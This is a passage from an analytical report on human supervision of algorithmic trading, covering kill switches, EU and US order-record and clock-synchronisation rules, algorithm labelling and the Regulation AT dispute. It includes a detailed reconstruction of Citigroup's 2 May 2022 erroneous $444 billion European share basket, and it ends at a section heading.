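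Tyler stopped trading, though it could probably have continued safely, because its staff could no longer monitor the trading closely enough to be sure. Many firms would have considered this a false alarm. Yet the case is useful evidence of a firm stopping without being forced to by a loss, and the incident report shows who made the decision and why.

RTS 6 requires firms to train staff in their business continuity arrangements and to review and test those arrangements every year. The arrangements include the policy for using the kill functionality, so a thorough test would check that the functionality works and have staff practise deciding whether to use it. RTS 7 requires venues' compliance staff to have access to the kill functionality or to be in direct contact at all times with people who do.

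Tyler held a more ambitious rehearsal in autumn 2018, when it hired a US law firm to help simulate a disaster. In the scenario, several failures made Tyler's trading strategies interact, build up large positions and set off a market panic while its monitoring was defective. Tyler had to relax some of its controls on paper to make the scenario possible. The lawyers then questioned staff as a regulator might and concluded that Tyler's protections were extremely strong. Tyler tightened some of its monitoring procedures afterwards.

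Tyler chose and paid the reviewers, so their praise deserves some caution, but the changes to its procedures suggest that the exercise was more than a formality. The exercise also tested whether staff could explain their decisions, which a check of the switch alone would not do.

Min and Borch found that the trading firms they interviewed generally had kill switches, but thought that Tyler had probably paid more attention to reliability than most. They warn that a firm could formally comply with MiFID II without making markets much more stable. There is little published evidence on how often firms rehearse using their kill switches, or how long people take to press them in a real emergency.

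### The comparison with autonomous weapons

Scharre treats the flash crash as a warning about autonomous weapons, which would select and attack targets on their own. In markets and war, competitors hide their systems' behaviour from each other, so the systems can interact in ways that nobody has tested. Scharre compares people's control over high-speed trading to that of an inattentive driver in a self-driving car, who has a steering wheel but is effectively a passenger.

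Scharre sees the important difference as being that markets have outside regulators who can impose circuit breakers on everyone. War has no arbiter who can call a "time out", so militaries would have to build their own fail-safes. Scharre made the same argument in Foreign Policy (2018), warning of a "flash war" on battlefields that lack the protections of a stock market.

One possible fail-safe is to keep a person involved in the decision, which Defense One (2015) calls a "human circuit breaker". The standard example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in 1983 when a warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Petrov thought a real attack would involve far more than five, so he reported a malfunction. Scharre points out that the Soviets could have asked the Pentagon over the hotline, but had little reason to trust the answer.

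Scharre argues that human involvement kept two accidents with American Patriot air defence systems in 2003 from becoming mass shootings of friendly aircraft, even though it did not prevent the accidents themselves. In the first, an operator approved an attack on what turned out to be a British aircraft, and its crew died. The army then kept its Patriots on standby. Days later, another operator responded to a false missile alarm by switching a battery to "ready". The operator did not know, or had forgotten, that the battery would then fire automatically, and it shot down an American fighter.

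The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law is more optimistic about copying market circuit breakers, and proposes battlefield versions that would automatically restrict what AI systems may do once a conflict passes a preset intensity. If Scharre is right that war has no arbiter, each military would have to impose these limits on itself.

Min and Borch discuss a related argument from Scharre's later work, that even a very careful organisation cannot make a fully autonomous weapon safe because its people are absent while the weapon operates. According to Scharre, the machine itself would have to be reliable, and no such machine has yet existed. Min and Borch agree that trading firms need fast automatic controls, since even Tyler took almost 30 minutes to press its kill switch. But they maintain that well-organised staff can do much to keep an incident from escalating.

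## What order records show about who or what decided

After an accident, investigators can usually establish what the software did, because trading firms and venues have to keep detailed records of orders. In the EU, these records also identify the person or algorithm responsible for decisions to trade. They contain far less about the people whose job was to supervise the trading.

### The records that EU law requires

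Under Article 17(2) of MiFID II, firms that use a high-frequency technique must store accurate records, in time order, of all their orders, including quotes and cancelled orders. Regulators can ask for these records at any time. The duty applies to a firm that has a very fast connection to the venue, lets software decide on individual orders, and sends many messages. "Many" means an average of at least two messages a second in one instrument on a venue, or at least four a second across all instruments there. Two a second is about 61,000 in a trading day of eight and a half hours, which is modest for an algorithm that constantly updates its quotes.

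The European Commission's RTS 6 requires the firm to record each order immediately after submitting it, with 28 fields for the original decision or the client's instruction and 35 for the order that goes to the market. Slower firms must also keep order data for five years under a more general EU rule, but not in this format.

Two other technical standards, RTS 24 and RTS 22, cover venues' order records and firms' reports to regulators.

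| Record | Who makes it | What it covers | How long they keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-frequency order record (RTS 6) | The trading firm | Every order it submits, and the decision or client's instruction behind it | Five years from submission |
| Venue's order record (RTS 24) | The trading venue | Every order it receives, including those that never trade | Five years |
| Transaction report (RTS 22) | The trading firm, which sends it to its regulator | Completed transactions only | The firm keeps the underlying data for five years |

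A firm must send its transaction reports by the end of the next working day, so regulators soon learn about completed trades, but they usually have to ask for order records. If a faulty algorithm sent and cancelled a million orders without trading, none of those orders would appear in the transaction reports.

The records are hard to falsify because they overlap. An investigator who distrusts a firm's version of an order can look at the venue's. RTS 6 also requires a firm to compare its own trading logs with information from venues, brokers and clearing firms, in real time if they supply it in real time.

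The EU revised its market rules in 2024, but RTS 22 and RTS 24 have not changed. ESMA consulted on amending both and decided in June 2025 to propose no changes, according to RegAlert's *Final Report on RTS 22 on transaction data reporting and RTS 24* (2025). It concluded that the main burden came from having several separate reporting systems, which small amendments would not fix. In July 2026 it recommended a "report once" system, in which firms would report each transaction once and regulators would share the data, as Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA final report on the call for evidence on a comprehensive approach* (2026) explains. ESMA expects to introduce the system in stages, so firms will probably keep filing the present reports for some years.

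### One order, field by field

Suppose a high-frequency firm's software buys 200 shares with the firm's own money. The table shows some fields from the RTS 6 record, with invented values.

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Client identification code | (blank) | The firm has no client for this order |
| Investment decision within firm | MM-0417 | An algorithm decided to buy |
| Buy-sell indicator | BUYI | Buy |
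| Initial quantity | 200 | 200 shares |
| Limit price | 20.01 | The firm will pay at most €20.01 a share |
| Time of the decision | 2026-09-15T09:14:07.3025118Z | Just after 9:14 a.m., universal time |
| Trading capacity | DEAL | The firm is using its own money |
| Execution within firm | EX-0032 | Another algorithm carried out the order |
| Time of submission | 2026-09-15T09:14:07.3025164Z | 4.6 microseconds after the decision |
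| Event | FILL | The whole order traded |

If a person had decided to buy, the investment decision field would contain that person's national identification code instead of the algorithm's label. Transaction reports under RTS 22 have the same two fields for the decision and the execution.

For the pension fund's sale of a million shares, the bank would enter the fund as the client and leave the investment decision field blank, because the fund made that decision. The execution field is harder to fill in, because a trader at the bank chose the strategy but an algorithm chose the time and price of each child order. The bank must name whichever of them was primarily responsible, using criteria it sets in advance.

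The field can name either the algorithm or the trader, but not both. If the bank names the algorithm, this part of the record omits the trader who approved the parent order. If it names the trader, the trader's code may appear on 500 child orders that the trader never saw. A bank could reasonably choose either, so the entry depends as much on the bank's criteria as on what happened that afternoon.

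The execution field also applies only to executed orders. A firm must still be able to identify the algorithm and the trader behind every order it sends, because its kill functionality depends on this. However, that information may be in another system.

The event codes also obscure some human decisions. When a firm cancels its own order, it uses the same code whether an algorithm withdrew an outdated quote or a person pressed the kill switch. RTS 6 does have separate codes for automatic changes and human intervention when a venue changes an order. The code for human intervention covers cases in which a firm with computer trouble needs its orders cancelled urgently. A phone call asking the exchange for help could therefore leave a clearer trace in the order records than an emergency stop by the firm's own staff. Because algorithms sometimes cancel orders in bursts, an investigator who saw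 hundreds disappear at once could only guess that somebody had used a kill switch.

RTS 6 has better rules for recording who changed the software. For every material change, a firm must be able to determine when it was made, what it was, who made it and who approved it. An investigator can therefore identify the algorithm from the label on a bad order, then look for recent changes to the algorithm's code. At Knight, such a record might have led staff to the 2005 change that disconnected Power Peg's counter, but only if they had looked back seven years.

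### Why clocks have to agree

Suppose one firm sends an order at noon, and another firm cancels an order 100 microseconds later. If the first firm's clock is 80 microseconds fast and the second's is 80 microseconds slow, the firms will record the order at 80 microseconds past noon and the cancellation at 20 microseconds past. The combined records will show the cancellation first.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/574* (2017) required firms and venues to set their clocks by Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the world's time standard, and limited how far the clocks could differ from it. The European Commission explained that regulators need to reconstruct every event in an order's life in the right sequence, often across several venues.

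The current rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... supplementing Regulation (EU) No 600/2014* (2025), now numbered 2025/1155. They arose from the 2024 revision, which extended the duty to companies that publish trade data or combine it into a single feed (a consolidated tape). The regulation took effect on 23 November 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Authorisation, organisational and transparency standards applicable to consolidated tape providers* (2025), but the clock rules have applied only since 2 March 2026. The limits are in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025).

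| Type of trading | Rule until 1 March 2026 | Rule since 2 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High-frequency trading | Clock within 100 microseconds of UTC, times recorded to 1 microsecond | Clock within 100 microseconds of UTC, times recorded to 0.1 microseconds |
| Other electronic trading | Clock within 1 millisecond, times recorded to 1 millisecond | No separate row in the annex adopted in June 2025 |
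| Trading by voice, quotes that need a human response, and privately negotiated trades | Clock within 1 second, times recorded to 1 second | Unchanged |

The missing row affects, for example, a bank whose algorithm is too slow to count as high-frequency. The Commission wrote that accuracy should match the type of trading, which does not suggest that it meant to leave such a bank without a limit. The omission may be an oversight, and the bank would be wise to stay within the old limit of one millisecond.

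In July 2026, the European Commission adopted *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... amending the regulatory technical standards* (2026), which changes the regulation's requirements for the consolidated tape for derivatives but not its clock rules. The UK kept the 2017 wording in its own article on the *Level of accuracy for members or participants of a trading venue*.

Only the precision of the timestamps has changed for high-frequency firms, and a more precise timestamp isn't necessarily more accurate. A clock that displays tenths of a microsecond can still be 100 microseconds wrong. Finer timestamps help sort events within one system, where a single clock times everything. Cboe's *RTS Phase III Changes Guidance Note* describes the exchange group's plan to go further and record times to the nanosecond, a thousandth of a microsecond, from the day the new rules applied.

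Two firms can both comply with the rules and still have clocks 200 microseconds apart. A typical race on the London Stock Exchange is much shorter than that, so the firms' own timestamps could not establish who moved first. The exchange's records can, because every message passes through its system. The rules are therefore too loose to show who moved first in the fastest races between venues, though they work well for slower sequences.

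Firms must document the exact point at which their systems apply a timestamp, keep that point consistent, and review the arrangement every year. A firm that stamps an order when the algorithm creates it will record an earlier time than a firm that stamps it when it leaves the firm's systems, even if their clocks agree.

These clocks are far more accurate than they need to be for judging human supervision. Even a simple human reaction lasts, on average, more than 1,000 times as long as the largest gap between two compliant high-frequency clocks. But the clock rules apply to "reportable events", such as orders and trades, and an alert on a risk officer's screen is probably not one. If an alert appears eight seconds after the event that caused it, on a monitor whose clock is four seconds slow, the log will show a four-second delay, and the firm will seem to have met the five-second deadline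 in RTS 6.

### Germany's attempt to label algorithms

Before the EU introduced its fields for identifying algorithms, Germany's High-Frequency Trading Act of 2013 required firms to attach to their orders a number that identified the algorithm responsible. In *What is an algorithm?*, Coombs (2016) draws on 15 interviews with regulators, exchange staff, compliance officers and others to study how this requirement worked.

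The exchange staff who look for market manipulation had wanted the rule. Their main difficulty was telling what had caused what, not the speed of trading, which they could replay in slow motion. One trader might run six strategies at once, nearly all of them legitimate, and staff could see only the trader's identity. A label for each algorithm would let them separate the suspicious orders from the rest.

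Regulators could have asked to see the code instead. When the EU discussed similar ideas, industry groups strongly opposed giving regulators access, because they feared for their trade secrets and doubted that regulators could make use of the code. The German regulators also objected that a manipulator was unlikely to hand over the incriminating part, and that no team could keep up with the reading because firms changed their algorithms every few weeks on average.

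Labels avoided these problems, but regulators first had to define an algorithm. After a year of consultation, they had collected definitions ranging from a single "if-then" instruction to a firm's whole strategy. They settled on the entire sequence of automated steps that leads to an order. If one program spots a price difference and another decides how many shares to buy, the combination gets one label. But a single program can contain many such sequences, and a surveillance officer told Coombs that what a firm considered one algorithm might need 5,000 labels.

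A firm also had to assign a new label after a material change, such as reversing two steps or altering an important setting. Regulators let firms judge which changes were material, since only the firms knew their systems well enough. One large firm built a formula that weighted each setting and calculated whether a change was material. Another gave its programmers sheets of examples. Some smaller firms barely complied, and compliance officers from different firms argued about what the rule meant.

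The resulting numbers were not comparable. One firm had assigned four labels since it began to comply, while another issued thousands a year. Nobody could use these figures to work out how many algorithms either firm had.

Coombs argues that the labels may be useful anyway. Exchange staff told him they wanted to see how one firm's algorithm reacted to another's, which only requires each label to refer to the same thing every time. He also found that the rule strengthened compliance officers by giving them a reason to make traders and programmers explain what their software did. He calls these findings tentative, and the people who praised the labels were often those who had asked for them. A label that covers a quarter of a firm's trading also adds little information beyond the trader's name. But his main point seems right, because an investigator tracing one algorithm through a single incident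 does not need other firms to use the same definition of an algorithm.

He also learned from his interviews that when German regulators asked firms to explain their algorithms, only some of the largest high-frequency firms could supply documentation. Some banks replied that they had bought the algorithm from another company and did not know exactly how it worked. This is worrying for human supervision, because a label can correctly identify the algorithm that made a decision even if nobody at the firm understands it.

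Part of the German problem also arises under RTS 22. Each set of code or trading strategy must have a unique label that stays the same once assigned, but firms still have to decide where one strategy ends and another begins. ESMA's 2026 complaint about how firms count their strategies suggests that firms still disagree about this.

### The American dispute over source code

The US came closer to giving regulators access to the code itself. In November 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) proposed Regulation AT, which would have required many firms trading futures with algorithms to keep their source code, with a history of changes, and to make it available to the CFTC and the Department of Justice on request. The agencies would not have needed a subpoena, a legal demand that the recipient can challenge in court.

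Supporters, including CFTC chairman Timothy Massad, argued that investigators might need trading firms' code to reconstruct a market disruption. Firms rewrite their software constantly, so the version that caused the disruption might be gone by the time a subpoena arrived. Regulators already handled other confidential records from these firms.

Opponents replied that source code is a trading firm's most valuable property and a firm should be able to contest a demand for it. J. Christopher Giancarlo, a CFTC commissioner who later became its chairman, objected strongly to dropping the subpoena requirement. Opponents also feared that hackers would steal the code from the government, which had recently suffered serious data breaches.

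In November 2016 the CFTC offered a compromise that would let it obtain code only through a subpoena or a special request that the commissioners had approved. The compromise did not satisfy the opponents. In 2020 the CFTC withdrew the whole proposal and instead adopted broad principles that require futures exchanges to prevent, detect and limit disruption from electronic trading.

The two sides were partly arguing about different things, because the supporters' best argument was for preserving the code and the opponents' best was against easy access to it. A rule could require firms to keep every version for five years and still make regulators get a subpoena to read it. The Knight case supports preservation because the SEC's explanation depended on the code's history, which the SEC obtained without Regulation AT.

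Source code would also be of limited help in judging supervision, because it can show whether a program could raise an alert but not whether anyone looked at the alert.

### The US audit trail and brokers' records

The main US database of orders is the Consolidated Audit Trail. The SEC ordered its creation in July 2012 because regulators had struggled to reconstruct the flash crash from separate sources. Brokers began reporting to it in 2020. It records each order from the moment a broker receives or originates it, through every change, transfer and cancellation, to the final trade.

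The audit trail covers US shares and share options, including shares that trade outside exchanges. It does not cover futures, so the mutual fund's sale in the flash crash would not appear in it.

For trading firms, its clock rules are looser than the EU's. Exchanges must keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of official US time, but a broker's clock may be off by up to 50 milliseconds, or a full second for orders people handle manually. Two brokers' records of electronic orders could therefore disagree by a tenth of a second, and thousands of the races that Aquilina and colleagues measured could fit in that time.

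The audit trail links orders to brokers and customers rather than to algorithms. It records whether people or machines handled certain steps but, unlike EU records, has no fields for the person or algorithm behind the decision. In February 2025, after years of complaints about privacy and the risk of theft, the SEC exempted firms from reporting the names, addresses and birth years of individual customers. Regulators can still follow a customer's coded identifier and ask the broker for the name. In November 2026, the SEC proposed taking direct control of the database, which could change its scope again.

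Brokers also keep their own records under SEC Rule 17a-3, which lists what they must record, and Rule 17a-4, which sets how long they must keep it. For a customer's order, a broker must note the terms, any changes, the times at which it received and entered the order, and the people responsible for the account. It must also identify anyone else who entered or accepted the order for the customer, or note that the customer entered it electronically. The broker must keep these records for three years, compared with five in the EU, and have them easily accessible for the first two.

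Rule 17a-4 also requires brokers to keep communications about their business, including internal ones, for the same three years. In September 2022 the SEC announced penalties of more than $1.1 billion against 16 firms whose staff had discussed business on personal phones and messaging apps without keeping the messages.

Since 2023 brokers have been able to keep electronic records either in storage that nobody can alter or in a system that logs each change and deletion with its time and, where applicable, the person who made it. A broker using the second option may therefore be able to prove who altered an old order record but not who read an alert.

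### Whether anyone must record an alert

An alert can appear on a screen without anyone opening it, and a person can open it without understanding it or dismiss it out of habit. None of the rules described here expressly requires a trading firm to record any of these steps.

RTS 6 requires firms to record alerts about the orders of clients with direct electronic access, but not alerts about the firm's own trading. Such a record would show when the system produced an alert, but a firm could comply without knowing whether the alert ever appeared on a screen. The order records under Article 28, the transaction reports and the venues' records have no field for alerts.

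Broader duties may fill part of the gap. MiFID II requires firms to keep records sufficient for regulators to check whether the firm complies. A regulator could argue that a firm cannot demonstrate timely responses without a log of its alerts and what staff did about them. That reading is reasonable, but a firm could answer that the Commission listed 63 fields for an order and could have listed some for an alert if it wanted alerts recorded.

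The EU has stricter rules for suspected market manipulation. Under RTS 6, a firm's surveillance system must produce alerts by the following day, and the firm must have procedures and documentation for following them up. A separate EU regulation on market abuse requires firms to keep, for five years, their analysis of the suspicious orders they examined and their reasons for reporting them or not. So EU law already requires a written record of human judgement about some orders. This is practical because analysts have hours or days to write down their reasons. Staff dealing with a runaway algorithm should stop it first, but a rule could let them write down their reasons afterwards.

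In the US, the Market Access Rule requires brokers to keep records of the design and yearly review of their controls, and the audit trail contains orders. Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to keep communications but not to create them, so whether an alert is preserved may depend on its form. An alert e-mailed to staff, as Knight's 97 messages were, probably counts as an internal communication that the broker must keep, but a warning light on a screen may leave no record.

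EU firms must record phone calls and electronic messages connected with their own trading and clients' orders, and keep them for five years, or seven if a regulator asks. The rule clearly covers a call in which a client places an order, but it may not cover a conversation between two engineers about a faulty server, even if that conversation is the best evidence of when the firm understood the problem.

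To establish what staff noticed, an investigator depends mostly on what the firm chose to log and what its staff happened to say or write. A log entry that an alert appeared is evidence that someone could have seen it. A click on "acknowledge" shows that someone using that account responded, though perhaps only to clear the screen. A message such as "is this us?" is much better evidence of understanding, particularly if a cancellation follows within a minute.

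RTS 6 requires firms to monitor how people with critical access rights use their computer systems, so a login record may show whose account was active. But traders often stay logged in all day, even when they leave for lunch.

Alert logs also lack the outside check that order records have. If a firm loses or alters its record of an order, the venue still has a copy. Nobody outside the firm normally has a copy of its internal alerts, or of the note explaining why somebody decided to ignore one.

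## Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Regulators can obtain a firm's internal alerts after an accident, as the UK's FCA and PRA did after Citigroup's London trading arm mistakenly sold $1.4 billion of European shares on the morning of 2 May 2022. Their *Final Notices* (both 2024) reconstruct the morning and give the times of some events to the second.

The regulators worked in parallel and their notices share many sentences, so the two notices are not independent evidence. As with Knight, no court tested the findings, because Citigroup settled. It did not dispute the FCA's findings, according to an FCA press release (2024).

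### A quantity instead of a value

It was a public holiday in the UK, but most European exchanges were open. A client asked Citigroup to sell 24,800 futures contracts on the MSCI World Index, which tracks shares in many countries. Taking on the client's position would expose Citigroup to losses if share prices fell, so a trader set out to offset part of the risk by selling shares. The trader, whom the PRA described as experienced, worked on the Delta One desk, which deals in products whose prices closely follow those of the underlying shares. The trader meant to start by selling $58 million of European shares.

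A spreadsheet tool that could have built the basket of shares was unavailable. At 08:54 the trader instead entered the order directly into PTE, the desk's order management system. PTE had one box for a basket's value in dollars and another for its size in index units. The trader intended a $58 million basket but typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so PTE created 349 orders in 13 countries worth a total of $444 billion, more than 7,600 times the intended amount.

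The trader checked the basket's size, but looked at only one field in PTE. That field normally showed the basket's value by multiplying the number of units by the index's last closing price. The outside data feed that supplied this price was down, so PTE used a default price of -1 and displayed -58,000,000. The trader had expected to see 58 million and clicked "Execute". Several other fields on the same screen showed the true total.

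The check was useless that morning because PTE only displayed the number the trader had entered, with a minus sign. An empty field would have been safer because it would have given the trader a reason to look elsewhere on the screen.

### Forty seconds for 711 warnings

At 08:56 PTE displayed a pop-up with a single list of 711 warnings, 65 from hard blocks and 646 from soft blocks. Only the first 18 lines were visible, and PTE did not require the trader to scroll through the rest. The options were "Cancel all" and "Override soft warnings", and the trader chose to override.

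The override did not affect the hard blocks, which stopped any single order above $2 billion or 200 million shares. They removed 58 orders worth $248 billion. The PRA counted 65 alerts, while the FCA counted the 58 orders. The two figures are compatible because one order could break both limits, as seven presumably did.

PTE then displayed a "Final Trade Confirmation" for the remaining 291 orders, which showed their total value of about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK". By 08:56:40 the orders were reaching CitiSmart, Citigroup's algorithmic trading system.

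The trader therefore had at most 40 seconds for both pop-ups, if the first appeared exactly at 08:56:00. To read all 711 warnings in that time, the trader would have had to read about 18, a full screen, every second. At a more realistic two seconds each, reading them all would have taken almost 24 minutes.

The notices give the time of the pop-up only to the minute. Even if it appeared at 08:55:30 and the time was rounded up, the trader would have had to read ten warnings a second to get through the whole list. The timestamps therefore show, without relying on the trader's memory or honesty, that nobody reviewed all the warnings.

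The trader could have read the 18 visible lines in forty seconds, and even one might have revealed the error. Most of the soft warnings were about single orders above $50 million or above 30% of a stock's average daily volume. The intended basket would have averaged only about $166,000 per stock, so a single order above $50 million should have looked absurd. But the regulators do not reproduce the 18 lines, so it is unclear what the trader could see without scrolling.

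The timestamps also don't show exactly how long the trader spent on the two pop-ups. The trader spent at most forty seconds on them and may have dismissed both in five. Citigroup could have measured this by recording the time of each click, but neither regulator gives those times.

More time might not have helped, because the trader also clicked past the confirmation, which had one important number that took only a couple of seconds to read. Habit is a likely explanation, though the regulators do not report what the trader was thinking. In November 2020, a trader on the same desk closed a PTE warning about price limits that turned out to matter, and said that traders often received it because of problems with market data and limit prices.

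PTE's most relevant warning was a soft block for any basket worth more than $100 million. It triggered, but PTE could not calculate the basket's total value without the index price. The warning, at the bottom of the list, showed only that the value was unavailable because of a lack of market data. The missing price had undermined two separate checks on the basket's size.

The FCA criticised the pop-up as poorly designed, since a good one would make a trader pause and think. Forcing the trader to scroll through 711 lines might only have made them scroll faster. Showing the total value on one line and requiring the trader to retype it would probably have worked better. ESMA later recommended this kind of effort for overrides.

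### What the automatic controls stopped

The FCA traced the basket through Citigroup's systems:

| What happened | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader created the basket in PTE | 349 | $444 billion |
| PTE's hard blocks stopped some orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| CitiSmart rejected others because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| The rest reached the algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
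| CitiSmart suspended most of these during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Some were still active when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| The algorithm had sold shares by then | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The algorithm sold less than 1% of the basket, but that was still 24 times the amount the trader had intended to sell. People had time to intervene and limit the damage largely because the trader happened to choose a strategy that spread the sales over the rest of the day in line with expected trading volume. A strategy that sold at once could have done far more harm before anybody reacted.

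A hard block on the value of the whole basket would have prevented the accident. Citigroup's Delta One desk in New York had used one since May 2013, with a limit of $4 billion by the time of the accident, but Citigroup never extended it to the London desk.

Citigroup also had a hard block on orders above 95% of a share's average daily volume. The FCA found that this block would have stopped every order in the basket had it applied to them, but it covered only orders that bypassed CitiSmart's algorithms. Perhaps Citigroup thought large orders were less dangerous if an algorithm split them into smaller ones, though the regulators do not give its reason.

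One control in CitiSmart suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far from its level when the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15%. Nobody reviewed it for the next two years. On 2 May the control suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion, and the FCA concluded that it would have suspended more at 5%. Raising the threshold was reasonable in March 2020, but somebody should have set a date to review it.

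Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside the UK was just over 4% below its previous close. The main Swiss index fell by more than 1.6%, and Citigroup sold about 108 million Swiss francs of shares on the Swiss exchange, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The UK regulators wrote only that the sales "coincided" with the falls. Prices recovered within minutes, but ESMA later organised an EU-wide review of pre-trade controls in response to the episode.

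### The staff assigned to watch

Citigroup's Algorithmic Service Desk normally monitored the orders that the bank's own traders sent through CitiSmart. The desk was short of staff, and one position had been vacant for a year despite efforts to fill it. Because of planned leave, the desk handed its duties to the Electronic Execution desk at 08:48, eight minutes before the pop-up appeared.

The Electronic Execution desk's main job was to watch orders from outside clients, and it did not ordinarily monitor suspensions of internal orders. Its duty to cover for the other desk was based on what the FCA called a "general understanding". On 2 May one member of the desk was responsible for the monitoring screen.

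Between 08:56:40 and 08:56:46, 284 alerts appeared on that screen, one for each order reaching the algorithm. Each reported an order worth more than $25 million. Nobody could read 47 alerts a second, but the PRA found that the screen showed the alerts were all linked to one desk and one trader. Hundreds of orders that large from a single trader within six seconds were enough to justify a phone call, even without reading every alert.

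The person covering the screen did not escalate these alerts or the later ones about suspended orders. As the market fell, the desk's staff answered clients' questions about it. They called other trading desks and checked newswires to find out what had happened, although the information was in their own system. They learned that Citigroup was involved only after the trader had cancelled the order, when a senior manager told them.

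The staff were clearly at work and trying to understand the market. The notices do not establish whether the person covering the screen saw the alerts and misjudged them or was too busy with clients to look, since "did not escalate" fits both. Training might help someone who misjudged an alert, but someone who never looked would need fewer other duties or a louder alarm.

A quick call could have prevented most of the sales. The algorithm ran for 13 minutes and 50 seconds and sold an average of about $1.7 million of shares a second. At that rate, stopping it after a minute would have limited the sales to about $100 million. Protecting the market required a faster response, because the index fell 4% within five minutes.

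The PRA thought somebody could have told the trader, who could then have cancelled immediately. The FCA was slightly more cautious, writing that escalation may have led to an earlier cancellation. The FCA's wording seems fairer, because a trader who had just confirmed a $196 billion order might have reassured a colleague before checking it again.

A second team, E-Trading Risk and Controls, monitored trading in real time. Citigroup had set it up in 2018 to meet the requirement for independent monitoring. The team covered every type of asset. Its system, HALO, passed on only some of the alerts from Citigroup's trading systems, and only eight of those about the basket.

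Both regulators' notices describe these alerts in some places as being about large orders and in others as being about suspended orders. Suspension alerts are more likely, since the PRA counted 234 of them and found that HALO had filtered out 226, leaving eight. The difference affects how early the team could have reacted, because the alerts about large orders all arrived within six seconds, whereas CitiSmart suspended orders only as trading went on. If the eight were suspension alerts, it is unclear from the notices whether the team received any of the earlier ones.

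The team e-mailed the Electronic Execution desk at 09:31, 20 minutes after the trader cancelled. It received no reply and followed up four hours later. The missing alerts may explain why the team did not realise how serious the problem was, but not why it waited so long for an answer. The FCA considered both the late e-mail and the late follow-up inadequate.

Citigroup had many controls that Knight lacked, including a staffed desk with a planned handover, live alerts and a separate monitoring team. These would have looked good in a written description. The large orders triggered alerts within seconds, so the five-second limit for alerts, which the UK has kept, was probably not the problem.

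### How the trader found the error

At 09:07 the trader opened Citigroup's risk system to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly. The trader expected to see a long position of $1.075 billion. Instead the system showed a short position of $800 million, concentrated in European shares and growing rapidly. The trader went back to PTE, found the mistake, and cancelled the order at 09:10:30 after several attempts.

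The trader found the error during a routine check of something else. If the colleague had not needed checking, the sales might have continued longer.

The trader took up to three and a half minutes to cancel the order after opening the risk system. The $800 million position on the screen gives a rough idea of how much the algorithm sold in that time. The position probably did not include the client's trade, because Citigroup would then have had to sell almost $1.9 billion of shares by 09:07, more than it sold all morning. If the $800 million consisted of shares already sold, the algorithm sold another $600 million while the trader found and cancelled the order. This is only an estimate, since the desk may have held other positions.

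The regulators do not explain why the trader, who knew the order was wrong, needed several attempts to stop it, and neither listed a failure of kill functionality among Citigroup's breaches. But Citigroup's internal auditors had warned in June 2018 that unresolved problems in electronic trading could leave the firm unable to monitor the use of its kill switch effectively.

### Earlier warnings inside Citigroup

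The PRA's notice covers the four years before the accident and describes several smaller incidents. In May 2018 a client asked Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, to move a position from another bank. The exchange rejected both orders because they were too large. The Electronic Execution desk saw the alert for the rejected purchase, split that order in two, and got the first part into the closing auction. It did not see the alert for the rejected sale until the auction had ended. Citigroup therefore bought two million shares without selling any. This pushed up the price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back.

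The same desk covered the monitoring screen in 2022, using the same tool. In 2018 the tool did not link related orders or rank alerts by value, so staff worked through the alerts one by one. Citigroup recognised that it should rank them by value. The PRA reports that Citigroup planned to finish its repairs by early 2019, but does not say whether the ranking worked on 2 May 2022.

In August 2020 internal auditors found that managers in Citigroup's European share-trading business did not monitor traders' overrides of soft blocks, including those in PTE, the system on which the trader later overrode 646 warnings with one click. The auditors also warned that mistaken orders might get through and disrupt the market. Citigroup's compliance staff reported the same lack of monitoring in October. Neither review covered the Delta One desk, so they do not prove that nobody monitored overrides there,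 but the desk's managers could have asked whether they had the same problem.

A separate audit in November 2020 found that only 61% of the Delta One desk's controls were effective. Of the 31 controls tested, 28 were manual and 23 could detect a problem only after it occurred. Citigroup therefore relied heavily on people to notice errors on a desk whose orders could reach the market in under a minute.

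Traders in another part of the business had been changing the limit on trade size in CitiQuote, a system that gives clients automatic prices for equity derivatives. Changes to the limit needed approval from an internal risk and compliance council. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders who did not know they needed this approval made about 985 changes without it, or more than three every working day.

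Only 31 of the changes were increases, and CitiQuote played no part in the 2022 accident. But for over a year, evidently nobody compared the list of changes with the list of approvals.

The incident of May 2021 was more like Knight's. A client sent an order for one company's shares, and Citigroup's order router began generating about 600 child orders a second. The exchange noticed at 14:27. Citigroup's technology staff asked the Electronic Execution desk for approval, and by 14:45 they had cancelled the parent order by hand. By then the router had generated 1,066,493 child orders. That would take about half an hour at 600 a second, so the fault probably began about 12 minutes before the exchange noticed.

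Four months earlier, Citigroup had asked its technology staff to switch off a check in the router that duplicated one in CitiSmart. Because of a software bug, this also switched off the router's control on duplicate child orders, along with its volume and price checks. The disabled control could not produce alerts, so the monitoring staff received none, and a count of alerts would not have revealed the 2021 incident. In 2022, alerts did appear, but nobody acted on them.

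Two audits in September 2021 concluded that Citigroup's electronic trading needed "considerable improvements". One found that independent real-time monitoring covered some areas but needed to cover more. The PRA had criticised Citigroup's controls repeatedly since 2018. In August 2020 it wrote to trading firms about the importance of automatic blocks on large trades. Citigroup assessed itself against the 11 issues in that letter and found weaknesses in all of them, which led to a list of 59 repairs.

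As with Knight's e-mails, hindsight may make these warnings look more important than they seemed at the time. Citigroup fixed a significant majority of the problems during the period, and an outside consultant confirmed some of its progress. In November 2020, auditors even judged the Electronic Execution desk's monitoring of alerts to be effective. In the PRA's account, none of the auditors mentioned that London lacked New York's hard block on the value of a whole basket. The warnings about overrides and monitoring were specific enough to act on, but they would not necessarily have led anyone to discover that the most important control was missing.

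### The fines and the repairs

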